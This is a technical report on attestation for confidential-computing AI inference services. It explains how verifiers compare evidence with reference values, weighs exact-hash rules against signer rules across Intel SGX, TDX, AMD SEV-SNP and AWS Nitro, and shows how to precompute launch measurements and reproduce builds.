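# Reference values and appraisal policies for attested AI systems

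## What a verifier compares, and who supplies each part

In remote attestation, one computer sends another a signed account of its hardware and software, so that the recipient can decide whether to trust it with data, a decryption key or network access. This matters most when the two machines have different owners. A company that rents a cloud server cannot inspect it, and the host's administrators can read everything in the memory of an ordinary virtual machine (VM). A confidential VM prevents them from doing so because the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host never holds. Attestation lets an outsider check that such a VM exists and what software started inside it.

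Most of the account consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or configuration. A component that is already running computes and records each hash as it loads the code or configuration. The hash identifies the code but does not show whether the code is any good, so someone has to decide beforehand which hashes and version numbers to accept, and revise that list whenever the firmware, driver or model changes.

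Suppose a hospital employee wants to send a patient's notes to a language model that runs on a GPU inside a confidential VM at a cloud provider. Before any text leaves the hospital, the hospital's proxy program requests attestation evidence from the VM. Several things could differ from what the hospital expects: the processor's firmware, the guest firmware that boots the VM, the kernel and disk image, the container that holds the inference server, the GPU's driver and its VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card), the model's weights, and the settings with which the server starts. Cohere, an AI company, sells a similar service. Its deployments report hashes of the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy, and measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver. The customer's data is held back until the check is complete.

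From here on, this report assumes that the verifier has already checked every signature and the freshness of what the VM sent, so only the comparison remains.

### Roles and messages

The vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, RFC 9334 (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), defines a role for each party and a name for each message. The confidential VM is the attester. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about itself. Most claims consist of a name and a value, such as a driver version or the hash of a kernel. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party acts on the result, here by sending the patient's notes or withholding them.

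A reference value provider, usually a manufacturer or whoever built the software, gives the verifier reference values to compare with the claims. An endorser, also usually a manufacturer, gives it endorsements, which are signed statements about properties that the machine cannot establish on its own. A chip maker's certificate for a processor's signing key is an endorsement, since a counterfeit processor could also sign evidence with its own key and claim to be genuine. The verifier applies a set of rules called the appraisal policy for evidence, and the relying party applies another, called the appraisal policy for attestation results.

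One program can fill several roles. On AMD processors, Cohere's proxy verifies the evidence in the customer's own environment, so it is both verifier and relying party. On Intel processors, a separate service, Intel Trust Authority, verifies the evidence and issues a signed token, which the proxy checks.

Product documentation often uses other words for the same things. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls its reference values "golden" measurements. Birkholz and colleagues point out that this term usually assumes a test for equality. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes a "launch endorsement", a signed file that includes the expected hash of Google's virtual firmware. In the RFC's terms, that hash is a reference value contained in an endorsement, which the RFC allows.

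### One reported value, several acceptable ones

*Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an update to the RFC that the IETF's steering group has approved for publication, sorts these messages by whether they describe actual state or reference state. Actual state describes one machine at one point in time, so each claim has a single value. For example, a VM booted one kernel, and that kernel has one hash. Reference state describes the conditions that someone would accept or reject, so each claim can have a set of values. Evidence and endorsements belong to actual state and differ in who makes the claim. Reference values belong to reference state. The appraisal policy specifies how to compare actual state with reference state.

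A policy that stores one expected hash per component works only until the first update. During a kernel update, for example, some machines run the old kernel while others run the new one, and the verifier has to accept both.

Thaler and colleagues give three examples of matching rules. Here they are on invented values (a real hash has 64 or 96 hexadecimal digits, depending on the algorithm):

| Rule | Reported value | Reference values | Outcome |
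|---|---|---|---|
| The value is in the allowed set | Kernel hash 7c1e | Allowed: 7c1e, 9a40 | Pass |
| The value is absent from the disallowed set | GPU driver 5.3 | Disallowed: 5.1, 5.2 | Pass |
| The value lies within a range | Processor firmware version 7 | Minimum 6, maximum 9 | Pass |

The rules treat unfamiliar values differently. If one byte of the kernel changes, its hash becomes, say, e208, which is not in the allowed set, so the verifier rejects it. If someone installs driver 5.4, which nobody has examined, the verifier accepts it because that version is not in the disallowed set. A disallowed set is useful for blocking known bad versions, but it is a poor defence on its own.

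A range only works for values with a meaningful order, which hashes lack. Security version numbers have one because a maker raises the number when a security fix makes older versions unacceptable. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential VMs, uses these numbers. The TDX module, its loaders and the processor hardware each have a security version number, which must reach some threshold. A minimum with no maximum admits future firmware that nobody has reviewed, on the assumption that the maker's later releases are at least as safe as its earlier ones. With the maximum of 9 in the table, someone would have to approve version 10 before any machine could use it.

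Birkholz and colleagues list another kind of check, which compares claims with other claims. For instance, a policy might accept driver 5.3 only on cards with a particular VBIOS version.

### Endorsements that apply on a condition

Some endorsements hold only for certain machines. Suppose that a processor model has passed a security certification, but only for units with serial numbers 4000 to 4999, and only with debugging switched off. (The example follows one from Thaler and colleagues, with invented numbers.) The maker can sign one conditional endorsement, under which the claim "certified: yes" applies if both conditions are met. If evidence arrives with serial number 4217 and debugging off, the verifier adds "certified: yes" to the actual state, next to the claims that the machine reported. A unit with debugging on would not receive the claim. The verifier keeps rechecking the conditional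 endorsements until it has no more claims to add, because a newly added claim may satisfy the condition of another endorsement.

The match determines only whether the maker's statement applies to this machine. Whether to trust the machine is a later question. The endorser, rather than the verifier's owner, therefore writes the condition and its matching rule. This means that a format for conditional endorsements, such as the IETF's draft manifest format CoRIM, needs a small matching language of its own. The owner's policy can then require "certified: yes" or ignore it.

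An endorser can also revise its opinion of something that has not changed. A maker may state that firmware with hash H is trusted, then learn of a vulnerability and state that firmware with the same hash is untrusted. Both statements have valid signatures from a key that is still trusted. Validity dates help the verifier work out which statement supersedes the other, but they do not stop an intermediary from forwarding only the older one before it expires. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs either a source it trusts to supply the current set of statements, or a separate signal such as a revocation list or a sequence number. An operator who copies a maker's list into a configuration file and never fetches it again also ends up relying on outdated statements, even with no attacker involved.

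### Who has the last word

Reference value providers, endorsers and even the attester may suggest how to compare a value, but none of these suggestions is binding. Thaler and colleagues give the verifier's owner authority over the appraisal policy for evidence, and the relying party's owner authority over the appraisal policy for attestation results. If a chip maker lists firmware versions 6 to 9 as acceptable, the verifier's owner can still insist on 8. If the verifier then reports success, the hospital can still refuse to send the notes because it does not want a particular GPU driver used with patient data.

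How much the hospital can decide for itself depends on what the result contains. The RFC permits a simple yes or no as well as a fuller set of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes results that contain an overall outcome, the driver and VBIOS versions, the outcome of the measurement comparison, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. A relying party that reads only the overall outcome leaves the decision to the verifier's owner.

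The verifier's owner also decides which components each endorser may vouch for. An operating-system vendor can be a good authority on its kernel but not on the processor underneath, so the policy has to pair each endorser with specific components, not just list trusted endorsers. The evidence cannot supply that pairing, because the attester would then be choosing who vouches for its components.

### How the measurements get into the evidence

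A launch measurement is the hash of a confidential VM's initial memory and, on some platforms, its processor state. The platform fixes it before the guest starts to run. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's technology for confidential VMs computes it. For each page of initial memory in turn, a security processor on the chip hashes together the digest so far, the hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The output becomes the new digest. Changing a single byte, a page's address or the order of the pages therefore changes the final value. The digest leaves out the contents of a few special pages, including one that holds secret keys that are new to each launch and would otherwise give every launch a different measurement.

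The launch measurement covers different components depending on how the VM boots. In a typical direct boot, where the host passes in the kernel along with the firmware, Asad and colleagues list the guest firmware, kernel, initial RAM disk, kernel command line and starting processor state as covered. On Google's cloud, the same AMD field covers only the virtual firmware. The measurements of the bootloader, kernel and later software go to a virtual security chip (a vTPM) that Google's hypervisor manages, so a matching launch measurement there does not identify the kernel.

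Software that loads after launch needs a runtime register, which accumulates hashes and which software cannot set back. Google Cloud gives the update rule, in which $H$ is a hash function, $d$ is the newly loaded data and $\parallel$ joins two strings:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel H(d))$$

Software can add to such a register but cannot write a value of its choice into it, so it can reach the same final value only by loading the same things in the same order. According to *They don't care about this* (2026), AMD's report has a single measurement, whereas TDX has five registers, four of which can change at runtime. In one design, described in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), the launch register holds the guest firmware's hash, one runtime register covers the boot components, including the initial RAM disk and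 the boot parameters, and another covers the configuration of the software agent that starts later.

Google's documentation works through the calculation of the vTPM's register 0. The register starts at zero and takes in three items: a text string with the firmware's version, a record whose number identifies the confidential-computing technology, and a separator. For firmware version 2, the result begins 0cca9ec1 on TDX and 50597a27 on AMD's SEV-SNP. The value rarely changes because it covers the firmware's version string and not its code, so it is convenient to use in a policy. To pin the code, a verifier has to compare the launch measurement.

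A register holds only the final hash, so the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch which component changed. The guest therefore keeps an event log that records each measurement. The verifier replays the log through the update rule, checks that the result matches the register's value, and can then apply its policy to individual entries.

The GPU produces its own evidence, so the server is what the RFC calls a composite device, one whose trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of several attesters. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a program in the guest collects the processor's evidence, the GPU's evidence and the guest measurements, all tied to the same fresh number from the verifier. NVIDIA supplies the GPU's reference values and, according to the *Introduction* to its manifest service, generates them as part of each driver and VBIOS build.

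Weights are usually loaded too late to be included in a launch measurement. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source inference server that hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the evidence, for instance through a runtime register.

| Layer | What the evidence contains | Who can supply the reference value | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware and microcode | Version numbers | The chip maker, as minimum versions | With each host update, possibly while the VM runs |
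| Guest firmware | Launch measurement | The cloud provider, or a customer who builds the firmware | With each firmware release |
| Kernel and disk image | Launch measurement or runtime registers, depending on the platform | The builder of the guest image | With each system update or changed boot parameter |
| Container | A hash of the container, or of the policy that says which containers may run | The builder of the inference server | With each release of the server or of a library inside it |
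| GPU VBIOS | The GPU's own measurements and a version | NVIDIA, in a signed manifest | With each VBIOS build |
| GPU driver | The GPU's own measurements and a version | NVIDIA, in a signed manifest | With each driver build |
| Weights | A hash that the inference server computes on loading | The model's provider | With each new version of the model |
| Settings | Boot parameters, or a hash that measured software records | Whoever configures the service | With any changed option |

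The operator of a policy does not control when most of these changes happen. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that updates to the AMD security processor's firmware can happen at any time because they are host events.

The operator also cannot appraise the rows in isolation. The inference server writes the weights hash, and in *Attestable Audit* the verifier trusts it only because other measurements cover the server's code. An unapproved server could load any weights and still pass the comparison by recording the approved hash, so checking the weights row is effectively useless if the policy omits the container row.

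## Choosing between exact hashes and signer identities

For each component, the policy owner decides what counts as a match. An exact-hash rule accepts only specific builds. A signer rule accepts any build signed with a named key, usually with a minimum security version number (SVN) so that old releases stop passing. If the company behind the hospital's inference server ships a new container every month, an exact-hash rule requires the hospital to approve each one. A signer rule lets the hospital approve the company's key once, after which the company decides which containers may run.

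Platforms differ in how they record a signer, so the same rule can take more work on one than on another.

### Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program, called an enclave, rather than a whole VM. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, describe how the processor records two identities for each enclave, one for the code and one for its signer. The evidence contains both, along with two numbers that the author chooses:

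| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE | A 256-bit hash of the enclave's initial code and data, the order and position of its pages, and their security properties |
| MRSIGNER | A hash of the author's public key |
| ISVPRODID | A product number that separates one author's products from each other |
| ISVSVN | The enclave's security version number |

The author ships the enclave with a signed structure that contains the expected MRENCLAVE, the public key and the two numbers. The processor checks the signature with the public key in that same structure, compares its own measurement with the signed one, and starts the enclave only if they match. These checks do not establish who the author is, because anyone can alter an enclave and sign it with a new key, and the processor will load it. However, the altered enclave will have a different MRSIGNER, which the verifier can detect.

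Intel's developer guide gives two example policies. One accepts a single MRENCLAVE, and the other accepts every enclave with a given MRSIGNER and product ID. Without the product ID, a policy meant for the inference server would also accept a test tool that the company signed with the same key. The policy must also check the enclave's attributes, since an enclave in debug mode should never receive a secret. Intel tells enclave authors not to change the SVN for bug fixes that do not affect security, so several product versions can share the same SVN.

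The choice between exact hashes and signer identities also affects which builds can read stored data. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it encrypts whatever it will need later, which is called sealing. The processor can derive the sealing key from MRENCLAVE, so that no other build can read the data, or from MRSIGNER, the product ID and the SVN, so that the data stays readable after an upgrade. An enclave can request keys only for its own SVN or a lower one. The simplest sealing function in Intel's development kit seals to the signer by default (Intel, 2016).

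### AMD SEV-SNP

On SEV-SNP, the launch measurement serves as the exact hash, and an optional identity block adds a signer. According to AMD's firmware specification, the block contains the expected launch measurement, the guest's launch policy (settings such as whether debugging is allowed), a family ID, an image ID and a guest SVN. The owner signs the block with an ID key, and a separate author key can sign the ID key.

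At the end of the launch, the security processor compares the expected measurement and policy with the actual ones, then checks the signatures. The guest runs only if every check passes. Later attestation reports then include a hash of the ID key and, if the owner used an author key, a hash of that key too. The verifier has to compare the guest's SVN with a minimum, because the launch checks do not.

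Asad and colleagues present the identity block as a way to stop a modified image before it executes, instead of discovering it afterwards in the report. A malicious host can bypass this check because the host supplies the block, so it can leave the block out or sign one with its own key. The modified guest then starts, and only the missing or unfamiliar key hash in the report reveals the change. The launch check is still useful for catching honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong image.

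A company can keep the author key offline and use it only to approve new ID keys. If the verifier's policy names the author key, the company can replace its ID key without a policy change. But if someone steals an ID key, the policy will keep accepting it until the policy's owner excludes that key's hash.

### AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated environment that runs beside an ordinary Amazon Web Services (AWS) server, known as its parent instance. The AWS hypervisor signs the evidence. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, held in platform configuration registers (PCRs):

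- PCR0 covers the whole image file, PCR1 the kernel and PCR2 the application.
- PCR3 identifies the parent instance's role, which is a set of AWS permissions, and PCR4 identifies the instance itself.
- PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image.

In AWS's sample output, signing an image leaves PCR0 to PCR2 unchanged and adds PCR8. A policy can therefore require the exact image, the signing certificate or both. An enclave in debug mode reports PCRs of all zeros, which a policy must never accept.

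None of the six values is a version number, so a rule on PCR8 alone accepts every image that the certificate has ever signed. Expiry limits this somewhat, since AWS's launch command fails once the certificate expires, but it also fails for the current release if nobody renews the certificate. Renewal probably changes PCR8 even if the key stays the same, because AWS's table describes PCR8 as a measurement of the certificate. However, AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes PCR8 as identical for all images signed with the same key. An operator can check this well before the first renewal by building one image with two certificates for the same key and comparing the PCR8 values.

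### Intel TDX

TDX has fields that look like signer identities, but no signature backs them. The Linux kernel (2025) documentation describes three, each 48 bytes long and fixed for the life of the VM. MROWNER identifies the guest's owner. MROWNERCONFIG identifies owner-defined configuration, such as workload settings, and MRCONFIGID identifies other configuration, such as the operating system's.

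The Linux kernel documentation shows that the host supplies MRCONFIGID, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG when it initialises the VM. Patchew's *i386/tdx*, a patch for the QEMU virtual-machine software, sets them to zeros by default. A dishonest host can copy a well-known company's identifier into MROWNER, so a match there does not show that the company approved anything.

The fields become useful when measured software inside the guest checks them. *Attestable Audit* describes how this works in Confidential Containers, a system for running containers inside confidential VMs. The host puts the hash of a container policy into MRCONFIGID and passes the policy to the guest, where software checks it against the hash before starting any container. The verifier then checks the launch measurement to establish that that software is genuine, and MRCONFIGID to establish which policy the software enforces.

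A verifier can apply a signer rule to the guest image itself by checking the maker's signature on a list of acceptable TDX measurements. The same method works on any platform.

### One year under each rule

Suppose the inference server has a new release every month, and some machines still run the previous release during each rollout. With exact hashes, the policy's owner edits the policy 12 times a year, each time adding the new hash and deleting the one from two releases earlier. A signer rule needs no edits for ordinary releases.

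Suppose release 7 has a flaw that exposes users' prompts. Release 6 does not have the flaw, and release 8 fixes it. Releases 1 to 7 have SVN 3, and release 8 has SVN 4.

With exact hashes, the owner deletes release 7's hash as soon as the news arrives. Release 6 is still on the list, so the operator can go back to it the same day.

A minimum SVN cannot distinguish release 7 from release 6, since both have SVN 3. Raising the minimum to 4 before release 8 exists would reject every machine. The company can avoid this by signing release 6 again with SVN 4, which SGX and SEV-SNP allow because the SVN is in the signed structure, not the measured code. Otherwise the hospital has to stop using the service or keep accepting release 7 until the fix arrives. Every verifier will accept the fix immediately, and a single edit is enough to raise the minimum after the rollout.

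| | Exact hashes | Signer and minimum SVN | Signing certificate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits for 12 ordinary releases | 12 | 0 | 0, if the certificate lasts all year |
| Extra edit to exclude release 7 | Delete its hash | Raise the minimum from 3 to 4 | Replace the old certificate's value with a new one |
| When the exclusion can start without stopping the service | At once, by returning to release 6 | After release 8, or a re-signed release 6, is running | After a release signed with the new certificate is running |
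| Other releases excluded | None | Releases 1 to 6, as originally signed | Releases 1 to 6, as originally signed |
| Total edits | 13 | 1 | 1 |

If 200 customers run their own policies, they must make a total of 2,600 edits a year with exact hashes, or 200 with either signer rule. Delays in making these edits matter more than the work, because a customer who is late in adding release 8's hash will reject the repaired server, and the company will have to keep an older release running for that customer.

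### What exact hashes protect against

The best argument for exact hashes is that the signer cannot substitute code unnoticed. If a court order or a dishonest manager led the company to produce a special build that copies one hospital's prompts, the hospital's proxy would accept the build under a signer rule, and the hospital would see nothing unusual. An exact-hash rule would reject it, so the company would have to ask the hospital to approve a new hash. The hospital could then ask other customers whether they had received the same one.

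How much exact hashes help depends on how they get onto the list. If the proxy automatically downloads whatever hashes the company publishes, the company has nearly the same power as under a signer rule, although the list leaves a record. Even a hospital that approves each hash by hand learns little if it cannot inspect the program. *Attestable Audit* points out that for closed software, the relying party has to trust the reference value provider for everything beyond the hash. Exact hashes are therefore most useful when someone other than the company has examined the build.

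Exact hashes are also awkward when two programs have to verify each other. AWS and Fireblocks, a company that secures digital assets, describe servers that check each other's attestation before jointly signing transactions. If two servers run the same image, each needs that image's hash to verify the other. But the hash isn't known until the build finishes, so the image can't contain it, and the servers have to get the list of expected hashes from outside the image.

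### What signer rules make easier

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw in release 7, a signer rule lets all 200 customers accept the fix within minutes of its release. Exact hashes delay updates and offer little benefit to a customer who approves every release without examining it.

Sealed data is the other strong argument for using signer identities. If an SGX enclave seals its data to MRENCLAVE, each monthly release is unable to read what the previous one sealed, so the old release has to hand its data over or someone has to supply the secrets again. Sealing to the signer avoids this. However, Anati and colleagues describe a case where losing access is better. After a vulnerability, a service provider may revoke old login credentials and issue new ones, and access to the old ones could do harm.

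### How signer rules fail

Intel warns that a thief with an author's signing key can write an enclave that passes as one of the author's own. The thief also chooses the product ID and SVN, so requiring a minimum version would not stop the enclave. An exact-hash policy would reject it, but would not protect data that the genuine enclave had sealed to MRSIGNER, because the thief's enclave can derive the same key on the same machine and decrypt the data. The development kit seals to MRSIGNER by default, so a company that keeps this setting could have its stored data stolen even if every customer checks MRENCLAVE.

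Recovery from a stolen signing key is also slow. Every policy needs the new key's hash, and enclaves signed with the new key cannot read data sealed under the old one. Someone has to move that data using a release signed with the old key. To prevent theft, Intel recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key, and using separate keys for test and release builds.

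Such a device does not stop an authorized employee from signing a malicious build. Fireblocks deals with this by building its images inside an enclave. The builder checks that several maintainers have approved a specific version of the source code, and it receives the image-signing key only after its own attestation succeeds. One maintainer alone cannot get a build signed. But a customer who checks only the final signature has to trust that the company followed this process.

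Honest mistakes with version numbers cause trouble too. A developer might fix a crash in release 8, leave the SVN at 3 because the bug seemed harmless, and learn a month later that attackers could exploit it. Because release 7 also has SVN 3, customers can't set a minimum SVN that rejects it but accepts release 8. The company can sign release 8 again with SVN 4, or customers can exclude release 7 by its hash.

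The host's operator can downgrade the service without a stolen key or a mistake by the company, by keeping a copy of release 7, whose signature is still valid, and starting it after the fix is out. According to Intel's guide, anyone may load an enclave, so the verifier has to enforce the minimum. On SGX, release 7 cannot read what release 8 seals under SVN 4, but it can still read everything sealed to the signer under SVN 3. After a serious flaw, the service therefore has to replace its old secrets as well as raise the minimum.

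### Combining the rules

A list of excluded hashes works well alongside a signer rule, provided the attacker cannot sign. Any change to release 7 breaks its signature, so an attacker who wants to run it must run it unmodified, and excluding its hash reliably blocks it. An attacker who has stolen the signing key can change one byte, sign the result and get past the list.

To guard against a stolen signing key, a policy can also require each accepted hash to appear in a public transparency log. The thief would then have to publish the malicious build's hash, which helps only if someone is watching the log.

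AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together, so that an attacker with a stolen signing key also needs a parent instance with the right role. The role check doesn't protect against an operator who controls that role. A sample key policy from AWS instead pins PCR0 exactly. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave*, written for a signing program that runs in a Nitro Enclave, always requires PCR8 and adds PCR0 in production. This lets developers change test builds freely while production accepts only approved images.

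Another option is to keep exact hashes but let a group of signers maintain the list. In the design by AWS and Fireblocks, a notary service stores the accepted measurements and can require approval from, for example, three of five authorised people before it adds one. Relying parties fetch the list, so they do not have to rebuild their software for each release. They also need a rule for verifying the notary itself. AWS suggests pinning the notary's measurements if its code rarely changes, and checking PCR8 if it changes often.

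The choice depends mostly on whom the relying party cannot afford to trust:

| Distrusted party | Suitable rule | What the relying party still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The host's operator, but not the software's maker | Signer, product ID and minimum SVN | The maker's choice of what to sign and when to raise the SVN |
| The software's maker | Exact hashes of builds that someone independent has examined | The examiner's competence, and quick approval of urgent fixes |
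| A single employee of the maker | Exact hashes, or a signer rule if several people must approve each build | Honest approvers, and evidence that the maker follows the process |
| Someone who may steal the signing key | Exact hashes, with stored data sealed to the exact build | A way to move data between releases |
| A maker that is honest but careless with version numbers | Signer and minimum SVN, plus excluded hashes | Prompt news of which releases have flaws |
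| A single administrator of the verifier's list | Exact hashes that several people must approve | The software that enforces the approvals |

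## Computing the expected measurement of a guest image you build

Whoever builds a guest image can compute its expected launch measurement before booting it, since the platform derives the measurement from known inputs by a published rule. Booting the VM once and copying the reported measurement is the easiest way to get a reference value, but if the host swapped the image before that boot, an exact-hash policy using the copied value will accept the swapped image and reject the real one.

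Suppose the hospital builds its own guest image for the inference server, chooses the guest firmware too, and rents an AMD or Intel server to run them. (Many clouds insist on their own firmware, which a tenant often cannot rebuild.)

### The digest chain on SEV-SNP

To launch a guest, the hypervisor sends AMD's security processor three commands, which QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* lists as SNP_LAUNCH_START, SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE and SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. The digest starts at zero, and each 4 KB page that the second command adds updates it. AMD's specification gives the exact form of the rule outlined in the first section:

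$$D_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(D_{\text{old}} \parallel C \parallel M)$$

$C$ is the SHA-384 hash of the page's contents. $M$ is 16 bytes of metadata, which hold the length of the whole structure, the page type, a migration flag, the access permissions and the page's address in guest memory. A calculator has to reproduce all of these exactly, along with the order of the pages. A 4 MB firmware file takes 1,024 steps, one for each 4 KB page. The hypervisor may load memory in 2 MB pages instead, but the security processor measures each of those as 512 separate 4 KB pages, so the result is the same.

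For some page types, $C$ is simply zero:

| Page type | What $C$ contains | What this means for the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hash of the contents | Any changed byte changes the digest |
| Initial processor state (VMSA) | Hash of the contents, with two clock fields set to zero | Each virtual processor adds one page |
| Zero | Zero | Only the metadata counts |
| Unmeasured | Zero | The host can choose the contents freely |
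| Secrets | Zero | New keys at each launch do not affect the digest |
| CPUID | Zero | The host can advertise different processor features under the same digest |

The security processor checks only the standard and extended ranges of processor features in the CPUID page, and it rejects values that don't meet its security criteria.

For direct boot, QEMU documentation by Murik, written for the older SEV and SEV-ES, describes a table in guest memory that holds the hashes of the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line. The launch measurement covers this table, and the firmware must then check the three files against it. QEMU fills in the table only if the operator sets `kernel-hashes=on`. Without that option, the hospital could compute a correct launch measurement that doesn't cover its kernel. Murik also warns against firmware that keeps settings in a writable store, because the measurement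 doesn't cover that store.

### MRTD and the runtime registers on TDX

TDX calls its launch measurement MRTD, which a Linux kernel patch by Yamahata (2025) describes as a SHA-384 digest of the build process. The host asks the TDX module to add each page, which contributes the page's address to the measurement, and then to extend the measurement with the page's contents in chunks. *mosaik*, an open-source library that precomputes TDX measurements, uses 256-byte chunks, so extending a full page takes 16 calls. MRTD depends on the order of these operations, so a hypervisor that adds all the pages before extending any of them gets a different value from one that adds and extends each page in turn. The builder therefore has to know both which firmware file the hypervisor loads and how it loads it.

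The four runtime registers record everything measured after the firmware. Sathyanarayanan (2025), in *x86/tdx*, compares them to TPM registers and names the operation that updates them, TDG.MR.RTMR.EXTEND. This operation applies the update rule from the first section with SHA-384. To predict a register's value, the builder lists the events in order, hashes the data of each one, and applies the rule to each hash in turn, starting from zero. With the usual open-source firmware, register 0 covers the virtual hardware that the host describes, register 1 covers the kernel, and register 2 covers the command line and initial RAM disk. The *mosaik* calculator computes MRTD and registers 1 and 2 but not register 0, which also depends on the host's tables.

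You can predict a register's final value only if the events that extend it always come in the same order. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which *Attestable Audit* describes, logs a hash of each file the guest accesses and extends a register with it. Programs that start in parallel may open their files in a different order on each boot, so this register has no single expected value. The verifier has to check each log entry's path and hash instead.

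### The inputs to fix

| Input | SEV-SNP | TDX | How to keep it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware binary | Launch measurement | MRTD | Keep the exact file, built without a writable settings store |
| Kernel | Launch measurement, through the hash table | Register 1 | Build it reproducibly |
| Initial RAM disk | Launch measurement, through the hash table | Register 2 | Build it reproducibly |
| Command line | Launch measurement, through the hash table | Register 2 | Store the exact string, since an extra space changes the hash |
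| Disk contents | Through a root hash in the command line | Through a root hash in the command line | Make the system disk read-only |
| Number of virtual processors | Launch measurement | Register 0 | Offer few machine sizes |
| Model of virtual processor | Launch measurement, under QEMU | Possibly register 0, through the host's tables | Name one model explicitly |
| Virtual hardware tables from the host | Not in the launch measurement | Register 0 | Fix the hypervisor version, memory size and devices |

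Neither launch measurement covers a disk that the guest mounts later. To include it, the builder makes the system disk read-only, computes a tree of hashes over its blocks, and puts the root hash in the kernel's command line. At boot, the initial RAM disk passes the root hash to the kernel, which checks every block as it reads it. Changing a file on the disk changes the root hash, and therefore the command line and the measurement. The disk has to be finished before anyone can compute the measurement.

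Another way to tie the boot files together is a unified kernel image, a single file that contains the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a hosting provider's guide, recommends it because a malicious host could otherwise change the RAM disk or command line without changing the kernel. This risk applies where only the kernel's hash is measured. QEMU's table covers all three files, so with `kernel-hashes=on` the unified image is mainly a convenience because there is only one file to store and compare.

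### How quickly the digests multiply

Suppose the hospital runs its VM on SEV-SNP in four sizes, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 virtual processors. During an update, two firmware versions and two kernel images are in use at once. Every combination has its own digest:

$$4 \text{ sizes} \times 2 \text{ firmware versions} \times 2 \text{ kernel images} = 16$$

If the fleet has two processor models, the number rises to 32. If an upgrade has also changed the virtual processors' initial settings on half the hosts, it rises to 64, although the hospital made only one of those changes itself.

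The original four sizes, two firmware versions and two kernel images need fewer entries on TDX because it spreads the inputs over several fields. They need at most 14 values: two for MRTD, up to eight for register 0, and two each for registers 1 and 2. A third kernel image would add eight digests on SEV-SNP but only two values on TDX. However, a policy that checks each TDX field against a separate list will also accept the old kernel with the new RAM disk, a combination nobody has tested. To prevent that, the policy should list the values of registers 1 and 2 in pairs.

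Storing the approved inputs and generating the 64 digests from them is safer than maintaining the digests by hand. Limiting the service to one size, one processor model and one set of initial settings reduces the number of digests to 4 during an update and 1 afterwards.

### Running the calculator

The most widely used calculator for AMD is virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, a Python program. For an eight-processor VM that boots a unified kernel image, the hospital would run something like this:

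```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus 8 --vcpu-type EPYC-Milan \
  --guest-features 0x21 --ovmf firmware.fd --kernel hospital.efi
```

The program computes a digest over the firmware, then adds the hashes of the boot files and finally the initial state of every virtual processor. The hospital can save the digest after the firmware stage and resume from it on another machine, which then doesn't need the new firmware file.

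Two of the options, `--vcpu-type` and `--guest-features`, are easy to get wrong. Under QEMU, the initial state includes a number that identifies the processor model, so `--vcpu-type` has to match the machine. Onidel tells customers to use EPYC-Milan for one of its plans and EPYC-Turin for another. `--guest-features` describes processor settings that the hypervisor turns on. According to virtee's documentation, the usual value was 0x1 until Linux 6.6 and 0x21 afterwards, because a debugging feature became active by default. The program's help text still lists 0x1 as the default, so an operator who omits the option can get a wrong digest from correct files.

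Onidel advises customers to run the calculation on a trusted machine, not on the VM they are checking, because a compromised VM could print the answer they expect. A script from Verda, a cloud provider, automates the comparison. It extracts the measurement from the attestation report, runs the calculator with the same inputs, and reports whether the two values match. Once they match, virtee's companion command `snp-create-id-block` can turn the digest into the signed identity block that SEV-SNP checks at launch.

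### Making the build repeatable

The calculator shows which digest belongs to a given set of files, but not whether those files came from the source code the hospital reviewed. To check that, someone has to rebuild the image from source and get the same bytes. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, Lilly (2026) describes the goal of letting an outside reviewer use the published source and configuration to rebuild the kernel that Meta uses in WhatsApp's confidential VMs and compare hashes.

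*They don't care about this* examined 115 projects that use SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP and could reproduce the measurements of only 10. Most of the others could not be fairly tested, because 88 projects did not offer both source code and a reference measurement. Of the 27 that did, seven had measurements that could be reproduced from public documentation alone, and three more could be reproduced after the developers supplied missing details.

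Most of the mismatches had mundane causes. Compilers embed the date or the path of the build directory. File systems list files in different orders, and archives record timestamps and owners. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework matched only when the researchers built it in `/_w/CCF`, the directory Microsoft's build server uses. Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, matched on Debian 11 with the developers' exact packages but not on Ubuntu 22.04, the platform in its documentation. The hash of Mystikos, another SGX runtime, changed with the file system on the build machine.

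If a build embeds keys in the image, the design has to change. The SGX editions of MongoDB and Nginx generate a new certificate during each build and include it in the measured image, so no two builds can match. A better design leaves the certificate out of the image and delivers it after attestation succeeds.

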